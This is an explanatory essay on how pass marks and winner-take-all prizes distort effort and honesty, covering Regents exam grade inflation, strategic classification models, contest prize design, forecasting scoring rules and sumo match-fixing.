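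By this method, graders lifted about 6 per cent of all core papers, and about 44 per cent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The practice was widespread, with graders lifting 24 per cent of borderline papers at the 10th percentile of schools and 56 per cent at the 90th.

### What the graders wanted

The evidence is against the idea that graders manipulated scores because schools wanted better results for themselves. Graders lifted 60 per cent of borderline papers in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for judging schools existed, and 42 per cent after both were in place. Schools that had missed their federal target manipulated scores no more than schools that had met it. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Graders in those schools lifted 41 per cent of borderline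 papers, compared with 44 per cent in the control schools.

Manipulation seems to have been a habit of particular groups of teachers. A subject's earlier rate of manipulation predicted its later rate well if the same teachers stayed, but hardly at all if they had all left.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, and had no data on individual graders. If they are right, a threshold can distort a score even when the person who controls the score gets none of the reward. Among pupils close to the pass mark, graders were less likely to raise the scores of those who were Black or Hispanic, or who had a record of absence or bad behaviour.

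### Could honest marking make the same spike?

The main objection to this reading of the data is that careful marking might also produce a spike. Essay marks contain errors, and the state had told schools to look again at borderline papers. A second marker who found points the first had missed would rightly raise some pupils to the pass mark.

But honest correction would lower some scores and raise others, leaving extra papers just below the re-marked range. Dee and colleagues found no such surplus below 50. In mathematics and science, where graders could add marks in small amounts, nearly all the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65. To produce this pattern by correcting errors alone, graders would have had to correct only in the pupil's favour and stop once the pupil had passed.

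On the English papers, one more essay point raises a score from 60 to 64, which is still a fail. If graders had only been correcting errors, they would have raised some papers from 60 to 64, which would have partly reduced the shortage of papers at 64. But that shortage was at least as large as at 61 to 63. Graders apparently left papers at 60 alone because they would have needed two extra points to pass.

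A broader worry about bunching estimates is that nobody observes the smooth curve, so part of any spike might come from how the test or the curve is built. New York City's tests for younger pupils help address this worry because they also had important pass marks, but the state graded them centrally and their scores showed no spike.

Changes to the Regents rules gave even stronger evidence. In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. The state banned re-marking that May, and then decided that teachers should stop marking their own pupils' exams. The city tried out central marking at some schools in 2012 before extending it to all of them. The share of borderline papers that graders lifted over the 65 line changed as follows:

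| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking at trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

A flaw in the curve would not have disappeared at the trial schools a year earlier than at the others. The city didn't choose the trial schools at random, but their earlier exam results were similar to the other schools'. The table doesn't show whether central marking would have been enough on its own, because no school had central marking while re-marking was still allowed.

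### Who gained from a lenient grader

The reforms also allowed researchers to estimate how raising a score affected the pupil. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored near the pass mark before and after 2011, and used pupils who scored safely above it to account for other changes over time.

Having a score lifted made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. It also made the pupil about 10 points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma, although the margin of error on this figure just includes zero.

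The two effects occurred in different pupils. Of those who failed because graders had stopped lifting scores, roughly half retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary Regents diploma. About 23 per cent never passed, but would have missed the diploma for other reasons. About 17 per cent lost a diploma that a lifted score would have given them. The remaining 10 per cent or so studied the subject again, passed, and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. Most of this last effect came from mathematics, where later courses build on the material in the first exam.

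Across the city, the old practice added about 1,000 graduates a year. These estimates don't cover the value of the diploma, which may have meant less to employers when graders were passing some students who hadn't earned a pass.

### Where to put the line so that people learn

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem under the name *strategic classification*. They ask how people respond to a known rule for accepting or rejecting them, and how a designer should choose the rule given those responses. In the simplest model, a person takes one test, and a mark gained by cheating counts as much as a mark gained by learning. The person's best response is the easiest way to reach the pass mark. If cheating is easier than learning, nobody learns, wherever the designer sets the pass mark.

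In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model the effect of each action as uncertain. Learning is harder than cheating but more likely to raise the score a lot. Suppose passing gives a pupil a payoff of 1. Cheating subtracts 0.1 from the payoff and adds between 0 and 10 marks, while studying subtracts 0.4 and adds between 5 and 15, with every amount in each range equally likely. A pupil less than 3 marks short does best to cheat, since cheating will probably add enough marks. A pupil between 3 and 11 marks short does best to study, and one further away does best to do nothing.

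With a pass mark of 65, a pupil on 63 would therefore cheat. The same pupil would study if the mark were 70 and give up if it were 75. Raising the mark doesn't end cheating, because at 70 a pupil on 68, who would have passed at 65 without doing anything, has a reason to cheat.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that a stricter threshold can still be worthwhile. In their model, a firm wants to accept qualified applicants and reject unqualified ones. A firm that anticipates how applicants will respond sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't. More unqualified people then choose to improve, while those who still cheat tend to be people the firm would want to accept anyway. This result assumes that anyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified.

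### A pass mark that is too low

Repeated tests give learning another advantage, because some of what a person learns for one test is still there for the next. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, build a model around this. In the version with a single pass mark, each round works as follows:

1. A pupil with skill *x* learns an amount *a*⁺ and fakes an amount *a*⁻. The test sees only the total, *x* + *a*⁺ + *a*⁻.
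2. The pupil reaches or keeps the upper level, and its reward, if the total is at least the threshold μ.
3. The pupil remembers a fraction γ of their real skill, *x* + *a*⁺. A pupil on the upper level also gains δ, because better classes or more attention from teachers come with it.

Each unit of learning takes effort *c*⁺, and each unit of cheating takes a smaller effort *c*⁻. The pupil values a reward next round at a fraction β of the same reward now. Since a unit learned today saves γ units of learning next round, its long-run effort is only (1 − βγ)*c*⁺. If this is still more than *c*⁻, no choice of thresholds can make the pupil learn. Otherwise, a well-placed threshold may make the pupil learn even when a single test would not.

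Suppose that γ is 0.8, β is 0.9, δ is 4, and each unit takes 5 in effort to learn or 4 to fake. The upper level gives a reward of 30 a round, and the threshold is 15. A pupil with a skill of 12 needs three more units, and does best to learn 1.75 and fake 1.25. Real skill is then 13.75. Forgetting reduces it to 11, and the upper level's help raises it back to 15. The pupil can therefore pass the next test without any effort, so learning the other 1.25 units instead of faking them would have taken more effort and gained nothing. A pupil who starts at 14 does best to fake the whole missing unit.

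Huang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the threshold is below δ/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the example. At such a threshold, the help from the upper level more than makes up for forgetting, and every pupil who starts below the line cheats at least a little. Nobody in the model gets caught cheating, and the proof requires a large enough reward for the upper level and a cost of cheating that is at least the larger of βγ*c*⁺ and (1 − βγ)*c*⁺.

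The result also depends on the help that comes with promotion. If δ is zero, no positive threshold is too low in this sense. The damage may be temporary, since the pupils in the example soon have more real skill than the test requires.

A threshold can also be too high. When it is somewhat above 20, pupils have to keep making an effort to stay on the upper level, so lasting skill is valuable and pupils close to the threshold choose to learn. When it is higher still, staying on the upper level takes more effort than it is worth, so pupils within reach of the threshold cheat for the reward and the rest do nothing.

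Between these two ranges, pupils near the pass mark learn, while those further away cheat. This reverses the pattern in the single uncertain test, where pupils near the mark needed only a small boost and cheating was the easy way to get it. Pupils near the mark can now expect to stay above it, so lasting skill is more useful to them.

### Several small steps

A single threshold can motivate honest effort only if it is below a certain height. With several levels, each promotion brings more help, so the designer can set the next threshold higher and still make learning the better choice. Huang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a suitable sequence of thresholds leads people to arbitrarily high levels through honest effort alone.

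A companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), leaves out the help from promotion and makes the test results uncertain. It compares a person who never cheats with one who never learns, when both look only one step ahead. If each threshold is only slightly higher than the last, the honest person does better in the long run, even though cheating takes less effort per mark. If the thresholds are badly chosen, people with no real qualifications can reach very high levels. This result is narrower than the first because it mainly compares two fixed habits, and people in real schools can mix them.

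All these designs adjust the pass mark without making cheating harder. New York instead kept the pass mark at 65 and made scores harder to change. The type of question also affects how easily graders can change scores. A chemistry exam in June 2001 consisted entirely of multiple-choice questions, which leave a grader no room for judgement. Its scores still bunched at the pass marks, but much less than those of similar exams with written answers.

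## Programming and forecasting contests with prizes only at the top

Only one entrant can win a first prize, whereas every pupil in a class can reach a fixed pass mark. Rewarding only the winner mainly affects how hard people work in programming contests, but in forecasting contests it also affects whether they report honestly, because a forecaster can submit a probability she doesn't believe.

### When the losers pay too

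Suppose two programmers compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them. Whoever puts in more effort always wins, and neither can get their effort back. Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because it works like an auction in which the losers also pay their bids.

In equilibrium, each programmer has to choose a level of effort at random, because the other could exploit a predictable choice. If one were certain to put in 60 units of effort, the other would put in 61 and win. The first would then do better with 62, and so on up to 100, where winning is no longer worth the effort and one of them would do better to drop out. But the other would then need only a token effort to win, so the one who dropped out could return and win with slightly more.

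Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the rival spends less than *x*. Spending *x* then brings an expected payoff of

100 × *F*(*x*) − *x*

A player will choose at random among levels of effort only if they all have the same expected payoff. A player who spends nothing wins nothing, so that payoff must be zero. This gives *F*(*x*) = *x*/100, meaning that each programmer is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. On average, each spends 50 and wins half the time, so neither expects a net gain, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

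Now suppose that the prize is worth only 50 to the weaker programmer. (It makes no difference to the result if the prize is worth 100 to both, but each unit of effort costs the weaker one twice as much.) The weaker programmer will never spend more than 50. The stronger can therefore win for certain by spending slightly more than 50, and keep a gain of about 50. In equilibrium, every level of effort that the stronger programmer uses must be worth that much. If *G*(*x*) is the probability that the weaker one spends no more than *x*, then

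100 × *G*(*x*) − *x* = 50, so *G*(*x*) = ½ + *x*/100

At *x* = 0 this is a half, so the weaker programmer gives up half the time. The weaker programmer expects to gain nothing, so the same reasoning gives 50 × *F*(*x*) − *x* = 0. The stronger programmer is therefore equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 50.

| | Prize worth 100 to both | Prize worth 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort, stronger programmer | 50 | 25 |
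| Average effort, weaker programmer | 50 | 12.5 |
| Total effort | 100 | 37.5 |
| Stronger programmer's chance of winning | 50% | 75% |
| Stronger programmer's expected gain | 0 | 50 |

Total effort falls by more than 60 per cent, partly because the weaker programmer often gives up and partly because the stronger one can then win with less effort. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) also worked out the equilibria for contests with more players, which can have many equilibria.

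A handicap, of the kind that Lazear and Rosen recommended for unequal workers, recovers most of the lost effort. If the weaker programmer starts 50 units ahead, the stronger one has to put in more than 50 units of effort to have any chance, and in equilibrium puts in between 50 and 100, or 75 on average. The weaker one behaves as before, so total effort rises to 87.5. The stronger programmer still wins 75 per cent of the time but no longer gains anything on average.

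### One large prize or several

An organiser with a fixed budget can also change the incentives by dividing the money differently. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) asked which division produces the most total effort when contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. As Moldovanu and Sela point out, he never said what the organiser was trying to achieve.

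In their model, each unit of effort costs a contestant *c*, which is lower for abler people. One of their examples has three contestants, each equally likely to have any cost between 0.5 and 1. If the first prize is *V*₁ and the second is *V*₂, a contestant's equilibrium effort is

*V*₁ × 8(*c* − 1 − ln *c*) + *V*₂ × 4(4 − 4*c* + 3 ln *c*)

With prize money of 100, the formula gives these levels of effort:

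| Cost per unit of effort | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the ablest) | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.90 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Average over all contestants | 45.5 | 38.6 |

A second prize encourages people of middling and low ability, who have little hope of coming first. It discourages the most able, because coming second no longer means winning nothing. In this example, the effort lost among the most able exceeds the effort gained from everyone else. Moldovanu and Sela prove that this holds for any mix of abilities when each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, so one large prize then produces the most total effort.

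A single top prize may no longer draw the most effort when costs are convex, meaning that each further unit of effort is harder than the last, as when a programmer gets tired. Extra work is then hard to get from the ablest contestant, while the others can still add some easily. In one example, where cost rises with the square of effort, the best split gives about 63 per cent of the prize money to the winner and 37 per cent to the runner-up, but this raises average effort by only about 4 per cent over a single prize. Moldovanu and Sela mention that the economist Avinash Dixit offered $20 to whichever student clapped longest at the end of his course. They recommend several prizes for that contest, since the pain rises steeply the longer one claps.

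The case for sharing the prize money is stronger when contestants are equally able. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that, under this condition and with convex costs, making prizes more unequal always reduces effort, as does adding contestants.

An example with three equal contestants shows why. Suppose that *x* units of effort cost *x*², and the prize money is again 100. As in the contest between equal programmers, each contestant expects to gain nothing, so each one's costs average 33.3 however the organiser divides the money. With a single prize of 100, effort varies between 0 and 10 and averages 5. With two prizes of 50, it varies between 0 and about 7 and averages 5.55. The single prize produces more very high and very low efforts, and the very high ones cost more per unit of effort. A fourth contestant would reduce average effort in the single-prize contest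 from 5 to 4.

The two theories disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about ability. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, a single prize helps the organiser because someone exceptionally able may have entered, and a large reward draws much more effort from that person. In Fang and colleagues' model, contestants are equally able, so there is no such person to motivate. *Choosing your own luck*, a later theoretical paper, points out that Fang and colleagues' result covers only contests without noise. It adds that if costs rise steeply over some ranges of effort but not over others, the best division may be neither a single prize nor equal prizes for everyone except the loser.

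The choice of prizes also depends on the organiser's aim. A teacher may care how much the whole class learns, whereas a firm that needs one good algorithm cares only about the best entry. In the example with three unequal contestants, such a firm has even more reason to offer a single prize.

### What programmers did when rivals joined

Testing these theories requires data on contestants' ability, their results and some change in the contest that they did not cause. TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests, had all three. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 of its contests between 2005 and 2007.

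TopCoder contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. A program tested their solutions, and faster solutions earned more points. TopCoder placed up to 20 people in each virtual room and paid cash only to the top two, who received $110 each on average. Each contestant also had a public skill rating based on past results.

The number of rivals in a room was close to random. TopCoder opened as few rooms as it could with no more than 20 people in each, so 300 entrants would fill 15 rooms, but 301 would be split among 16 rooms of about 19. It then assigned people to rooms at random. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare similar programmers who faced slightly different numbers of rivals.

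Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts that programmers' responses to another rival depend on their ability. The weakest should hardly respond, since they were unlikely to win anyway. Those in the middle should try less, because the newcomer is probably about as good as they are and makes an already close race harder to win. The best should try harder, because they have a lot to lose if others catch up and can manage the extra effort to stay ahead.

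When the number of programmers in a room rose from 17 to 19, the weakest scored about the same, those in the middle scored less, and the very best scored more. Only about 5 per cent of the results came from this last group. Boudreau and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair of room sizes in the data and found a similar pattern in 12 of 15 cases. In the other three, which all started from 18 or 19 people, an extra rival made almost no difference.

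The TopCoder results are good evidence that the response to competition depends on skill, but weaker evidence about prizes, because TopCoder changed the number of rivals and not how it split the money. Boudreau and colleagues fitted the model to the scores, assuming that each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome. The model fitted about as well as a flexible curve, and allowing the burden of each additional unit to rise didn't improve the fit. This gives some indirect support for offering a single large prize.

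However, estimates from the fitted model suggest that programmers also valued finishing in the top ten, even in places that paid nothing, perhaps because employers such as Google and Microsoft looked at the ratings. So a contest that pays cash only at the top may have other rewards further down. Boudreau and colleagues saw no reason for anyone to lose on purpose, since a low rating brought no benefits, unlike a low finish in some sports leagues.

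The model was also used to simulate other contest designs. If TopCoder split these programmers into two equal divisions by skill and moved prize money to the upper division until it had seven times as much as the lower, the top score would rise by about 1,226 points in the upper division and fall by about 330 in the lower. The size of the increase is hard to take literally, because the three problems were usually worth 1,750 points in total and the best score in the data was already 1,722.

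### Facing someone much better

In the all-pay auction, a gap in ability makes both players try less hard. The evidence that the weaker player does so is fairly consistent. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a later TopCoder study of 1,677 programmers, compares people just above and just below the rating that separates the upper division from the lower. Those just above it face much stronger opponents, and the study finds that programmers perform worse against such opponents.

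The stronger player doesn't always relax against a weaker opponent. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches, in which a random draw pairs favourites with opponents of varying ability. Darts players can't obstruct each other, so each player's score reflects their own performance. As the gap in ability widened, the weaker player did worse, but the stronger one did slightly better.

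Brox and Goller suggest two explanations. Favourites may lose their nerve in close matches, or they may work to avoid the embarrassment of losing to a much weaker player. Performance at darts depends more on concentration than on effort, so the result might not apply to a contest where entrants decide how many evenings to spend on a program.

Darts also gives one player, partly by chance, a built-in advantage that works like a small head start. When the weaker player had it, that player performed better and the favourite no worse. But in the all-pay auction, the head start's effect came entirely from changes in the favourite's behaviour. Brox and Goller also cite an auction experiment in which favourites bid less aggressively, which cancelled out the gain. Handicaps seem to help the weaker side fairly reliably, but their effect on the favourite probably depends on the contest.

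*Creativity Under Fire* (2020) finds that more intense competition in commercial logo contests led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier ones. When competition became very intense, they stopped investing in new entries.

### A score that rewards honesty

In a forecasting contest, entrants report how likely they think an event is, and the organiser scores them once the result is known. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is highest when forecasters report what they really believe. Meteorologists developed such rules from the 1950s onwards. A common one is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score:

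*R*(*y*, *x*) = 1 − (*y* − *x*)²

Here *y* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is *p* expects a score of

*p* × [1 − (1 − *y*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *y*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*y* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *y* equals *p*. Suppose a forecaster, Ruth, believes the probability of rain is 0.8. She expects a score of 0.84 if she reports 0.8, 0.83 if she reports 0.9, and 0.80 if she claims to be certain of rain. If the organiser pays her in proportion to her score, she maximises her expected pay by reporting what she believes.

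Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a proper score can distort which questions people answer, even though it rewards honest forecasts on each one. Many platforms average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster with an average error of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected error on it would be above 0.16.

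### Why a prize for the best score rewards exaggeration

Organisers rarely pay forecasters in proportion to their scores. Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose program best predicted how customers would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, gave its top 2 per cent the title of superforecaster and paid for them to travel to a conference. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay out.

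Forecasters competing for a top prize have to beat their rivals, and maximising their expected score is not always the best way to do so. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Ruth believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival Sam believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, Sam scores better when the event happens and Ruth scores better when it doesn't, so by her own estimate Ruth has only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

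If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80 per cent likely. Her expected score falls from 0.84 to about 0.82, but her chance of winning the top prize is four times as high. Similarly, an agent just short of a bonus threshold gains from gambling.

Sam can respond by reporting a probability above 0.95. If each forecaster knows the other's belief and keeps trying to get ahead, both end up claiming certainty. Neither then wants to lower their forecast, because the organiser settles a tie by tossing a coin, while a lower forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organiser receives two forecasts of 100 per cent and can't tell that the forecasters disagreed.

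Real forecasters don't know their rivals' beliefs, which makes it harder to choose what to report. In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed such a game between two forecasters who each value both their score and a bonus for coming first. According to a summary by Witkowski and colleagues, forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities in equilibrium than they believe.

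In 2017, Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran a contest to predict the results of March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he built one model of which team would win each game and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were.

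Landgraf broke no rules. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that when entrants behave this way, the organiser doesn't get the winner's most accurate forecast, and some of the effort that could have improved the forecast goes into predicting what competitors will do. One winner's interview can't show how common the tactic is.

Sempere and Lawsen found a similar incentive at Metaculus, a forecasting website whose tournaments paid prizes only to the top few forecasters. Forecasters could improve their chance of a prize by distorting their probabilities. They also had reason not to share what they knew, since helping a rival could push them out of the top places. Sempere and Lawsen don't measure how many forecasters acted on these incentives.

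Contests that reward only the top forecast sometimes favour a small departure from the other forecasts over an extreme one. Suppose three people must estimate a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest estimate wins. If all three give their honest estimate of 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance. If one of them switches to 0.49, that person wins nearly half the time, but switching to 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

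Some exaggeration may even help the organiser. According to Witkowski and colleagues, a 2013 study by Lichtendahl and others found that the simple average of strategic forecasts can be more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. When honest forecasters share much of the same information, their average tends to be too cautious, and exaggeration partly corrects for this. The result comes from one model of what forecasters know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts make this correction themselves and can use honest reports.

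### Why the rule needs an element of chance

Changing the scoring formula alone doesn't fix the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition, one in which the reports and outcomes fully decide the winner, can be *strictly truthful*. In a strictly truthful competition, an honest report always gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning than any other report.

The proof is mostly counting. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, any report Ruth makes leads to one of four results: she wins whatever happens, she wins only if the event happens, she wins only if it doesn't, or she never wins. But she can report infinitely many probabilities, so at least two lead to the same result. If she believes one and reports the other, her chance of winning is the same. More events add more possible patterns of winning and losing, but the number remains finite.

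The theorem is consistent with some deterministic rules that don't reward lying. For example, a rule that always gave the prize to the first person to register would give nobody a reason either to lie or to be honest. To reward every small improvement in honesty, the organiser needs a chance of winning that can change by small amounts.

### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a lottery in which better forecasts get better odds. With *n* forecasters and one event, forecaster *i* wins with probability

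*f*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (forecaster *i*'s score − average score of the others)

The score can come from any proper scoring rule that stays between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic rule. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others'. The chances always add up to 1 because one forecaster's gain is the others' loss.

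In this formula, Ruth's report affects her own score but not the others' average, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. This holds even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

Forecasters would no longer do best by reporting honestly if each one's chance of winning were simply their score divided by the total of all the scores. The total is usually lower when something unexpected happens, so a point would then be worth more, and forecasters would lean towards the less likely outcome. With Sam reporting 0.9, Ruth's chance of winning would be 52.5 per cent if she honestly reported 0.8 and 52.9 per cent if she reported 0.7.

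Under the proposed formula, honest reports from Ruth and Sam lead to the following odds:

| | Ruth's score (reports 0.8) | Sam's score (reports 0.9) | Ruth's chance | Sam's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.96 | 0.99 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| It doesn't happen | 0.36 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| On average, if the true probability is 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Reporting 0.95 would now lower Ruth's average chance of winning to 49.4 per cent, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. But she is barely more likely to win than Sam, even though she has the probability exactly right.

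Witkowski and colleagues consider mechanisms for two forecasters and one event that treat both forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favour the more accurate one. They prove that no such mechanism could give Ruth better odds here and still be strictly truthful.

The lottery also gives forecasters little reason to work. If the prize is $1,000 and research could correct Sam's forecast from 0.9 to 0.8, his chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point, which is worth $5. Paying each forecaster $500 times their score would give the same incentive. In a lottery with 100 forecasters, the same improvement would be worth ten cents. The organiser still awards only one prize, but the lottery loses most of the extra effort that a top prize can motivate.

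Two of the problems that Sempere and Lawsen describe also remain. Forecasters still have reason to keep information to themselves, because helping a rival lowers their own chance of a prize. Someone who enters under several names gets a separate chance with each name, so the organiser has to check who the entrants are.

### Choosing the best forecaster over many questions

With many questions, the organiser could average each person's chances over all of them and hold a single draw. This is equivalent to picking one question at random and running the lottery on it alone. Forecasters would still do best by reporting their true beliefs, but the draw would waste most of the evidence. Ruth would still have a 50.5 per cent chance after a thousand questions like the first. In a field of *n* forecasters, nobody can have a chance above 2/*n*, so the best of 100 would win at most 2 per cent of the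 time.

Witkowski and colleagues' second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better chance on any one question always improves the chance of winning overall, so honesty is still the best policy. Small advantages now add up. If every question has a true probability of 0.8, and Ruth always reports 0.8 while Sam always reports 0.9, her chance of the prize grows roughly like this:

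| Number of questions | A lottery for each question | Highest total score, if both were honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 54% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 62% | more than 99% |
| 10,000 | 84% | almost 100% |

The last column shows how much information the lotteries discard. Ranking the two by total score would identify Ruth as the better forecaster far sooner, but only if both kept reporting honestly, which ranking doesn't guarantee. Ruth and Sam are close in ability, and a larger gap would take fewer questions to detect. Even so, a contest with a few dozen questions would often give the prize to the weaker forecaster.

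The second design also needs the questions to be independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Many contests have related questions. In March Madness, for example, a team that unexpectedly wins its first game is probably better than people thought, which affects its chances in the next. If all the questions were copies of one another, no design could reliably find the best forecaster, because answers after the first would add no information. When questions are related, only the single draw still guarantees honesty, and asking more questions doesn't improve its odds of picking the best forecaster.

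## Sumo wrestling and the eighth win

In professional sumo, a wrestler may gain by letting his opponent win, because the same bout can be worth far more to one of them than to the other. Forecasters competing for a single prize, by contrast, gain nothing by helping a rival.

The nearly 70 wrestlers in the top two divisions fight in six 15-day tournaments a year, with one bout a day. After each tournament, officials revise a ranking that determines every wrestler's salary and status. A wrestler with at least eight wins is sure to rise, and otherwise he falls. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that the eighth win was worth about 11 places on average, while any other win was worth about three. By their rough estimate, each place was worth $3,000 a year.

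### A bout worth more to one side

Suppose that on the last day Kenji has seven wins and seven losses, and his opponent Taro has eight wins and six losses. Winning would be worth 11 places, or $33,000, to Kenji, and three places, or $9,000, to Taro. If they are equally good, they can compare an honest bout with one that Taro agrees to lose:

| | Honest bout, on average | Taro loses on purpose | Difference |
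|---|---|---|---|
| Kenji | $16,500 | $33,000 | +$16,500 |
| Taro | $4,500 | $0 | −$4,500 |
| Both together | $21,000 | $33,000 | +$12,000 |

Any payment from Kenji to Taro between $4,500 and $16,500 would leave both of them better off, because the win is worth more to Kenji than to Taro. Taro benefits only from the payment, unlike a team that loses to get a better choice of new players.

In *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, Hori and Iwamoto (2013) set out when such a deal is possible. In simplified form, let *p* be Taro's chance of winning an honest bout, and let *V*ₖ and *V*ₜ be the value of the win to Kenji and to Taro. If each also risks an average penalty of *r* for getting caught, a price *b* suits them both when

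*p* × *V*ₜ + *r* < *b* < *p* × *V*ₖ − *r*

In the example, no price works once *r* reaches $6,000. The full version includes the cost of raising the money and the risk of injury in an honest bout. The risk of injury makes a fixed bout more attractive.

Neither wrestler could go to court if the other broke the agreement. If Kenji paid first, Taro could keep the money and win anyway, and if Taro lost first, Kenji could refuse to pay.

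Kenji could instead promise to lose their next bout. If a win is then worth the ordinary three places to each of them, a certain win instead of an even chance gains Taro 1.5 places, exactly what he gives up today. But they might not meet again soon. In Duggan and Levitt's data, 74 per cent of wrestlers who met when one needed an eighth win met again within a year. At those odds the promise is worth only about 1.1 places, so Taro would also want some money, or a favour when he needs his own eighth win.

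In the next bout, Kenji could gain 1.5 places by breaking his promise and fighting honestly. A deal settled with a returned win is worth four places to him, so he should keep his word if breaking it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of losing him another such deal. Hori and Iwamoto assume that wrestlers almost never break these agreements, because doing so would lose them the trust of the whole sumo community.

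### Too many wrestlers with eight wins

Duggan and Levitt collected data on nearly every official bout in the top two divisions from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts involving 281 wrestlers. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 per cent of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 per cent with seven and 26.0 per cent with eight. This comparison didn't require the fitted curve that researchers used for school tests.

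They then looked at wrestlers *on the margin*, meaning those who could still finish on either side of the threshold. On the last day these are the wrestlers with seven wins, and on the day before, those with six or seven. Duggan and Levitt compared how often these men won with how often they would normally be expected to win, including in other bouts against the same opponent:

| Day of the tournament | Extra wins on the margin, percentage points | Share of these bouts fixed, if fixing explains all the extra wins |
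|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 50% |
| 14 | 15 | 28% |
| 13 | 11 | 22% |
| 12 | 5 | 10% |
| 11 | none detected | – |

Fixing an even bout raises the chosen winner's chance from 50% to 100%. An average rise of 25 percentage points on the last day would therefore mean that wrestlers had fixed half of these bouts.

### Extra effort or a fixed bout

But extra effort could produce the same figures. A wrestler who stands to gain 11 places has good reason to try harder than an opponent who stands to gain three, and more reason as the tournament nears its end.

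Duggan and Levitt's best evidence against this explanation comes from rematches. Wrestlers who had won on the margin lost their next meeting with the same opponent about 10 percentage points more often than expected from their surrounding bouts, but results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost on the margin showed no such dip, as expected if they had no favour to return.

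Winning a bout did not generally make a wrestler more likely to lose his next one against the same man, as it might have if beaten opponents tried harder out of revenge. The winner also did no worse at the next meeting when both wrestlers had been on the margin, so that neither had a reason to concede.

Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers returned about two-thirds of the extra wins in this way. They thought this was too little to be the only compensation and mention rumours of cash payments, but had no data on them.

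The advantage of being on the margin disappeared in the tournaments of May 1996, November 1999 and January 2000, when former wrestlers' allegations of fixing were in the news. An eighth win was as valuable as ever, so wrestlers had just as much reason to try hard. However, this evidence covers only three tournaments, and in one of the three versions of the analysis the difference from other tournaments was small enough to be chance.

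The pattern also varied between *stables*, the groups in which wrestlers live and train under a master who benefits from their success. Members of the same stable don't fight each other. For every 10 percentage points that wrestlers on the margin added to their win rate in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler on the margin was three percentage points more likely to win. The measure combines wins by both stables, which suggests that they exchanged favours. If one stable's wrestlers could simply raise their effort for important bouts, they should also have been good at resisting opponents who needed a win, and the two effects would tend to cancel out.

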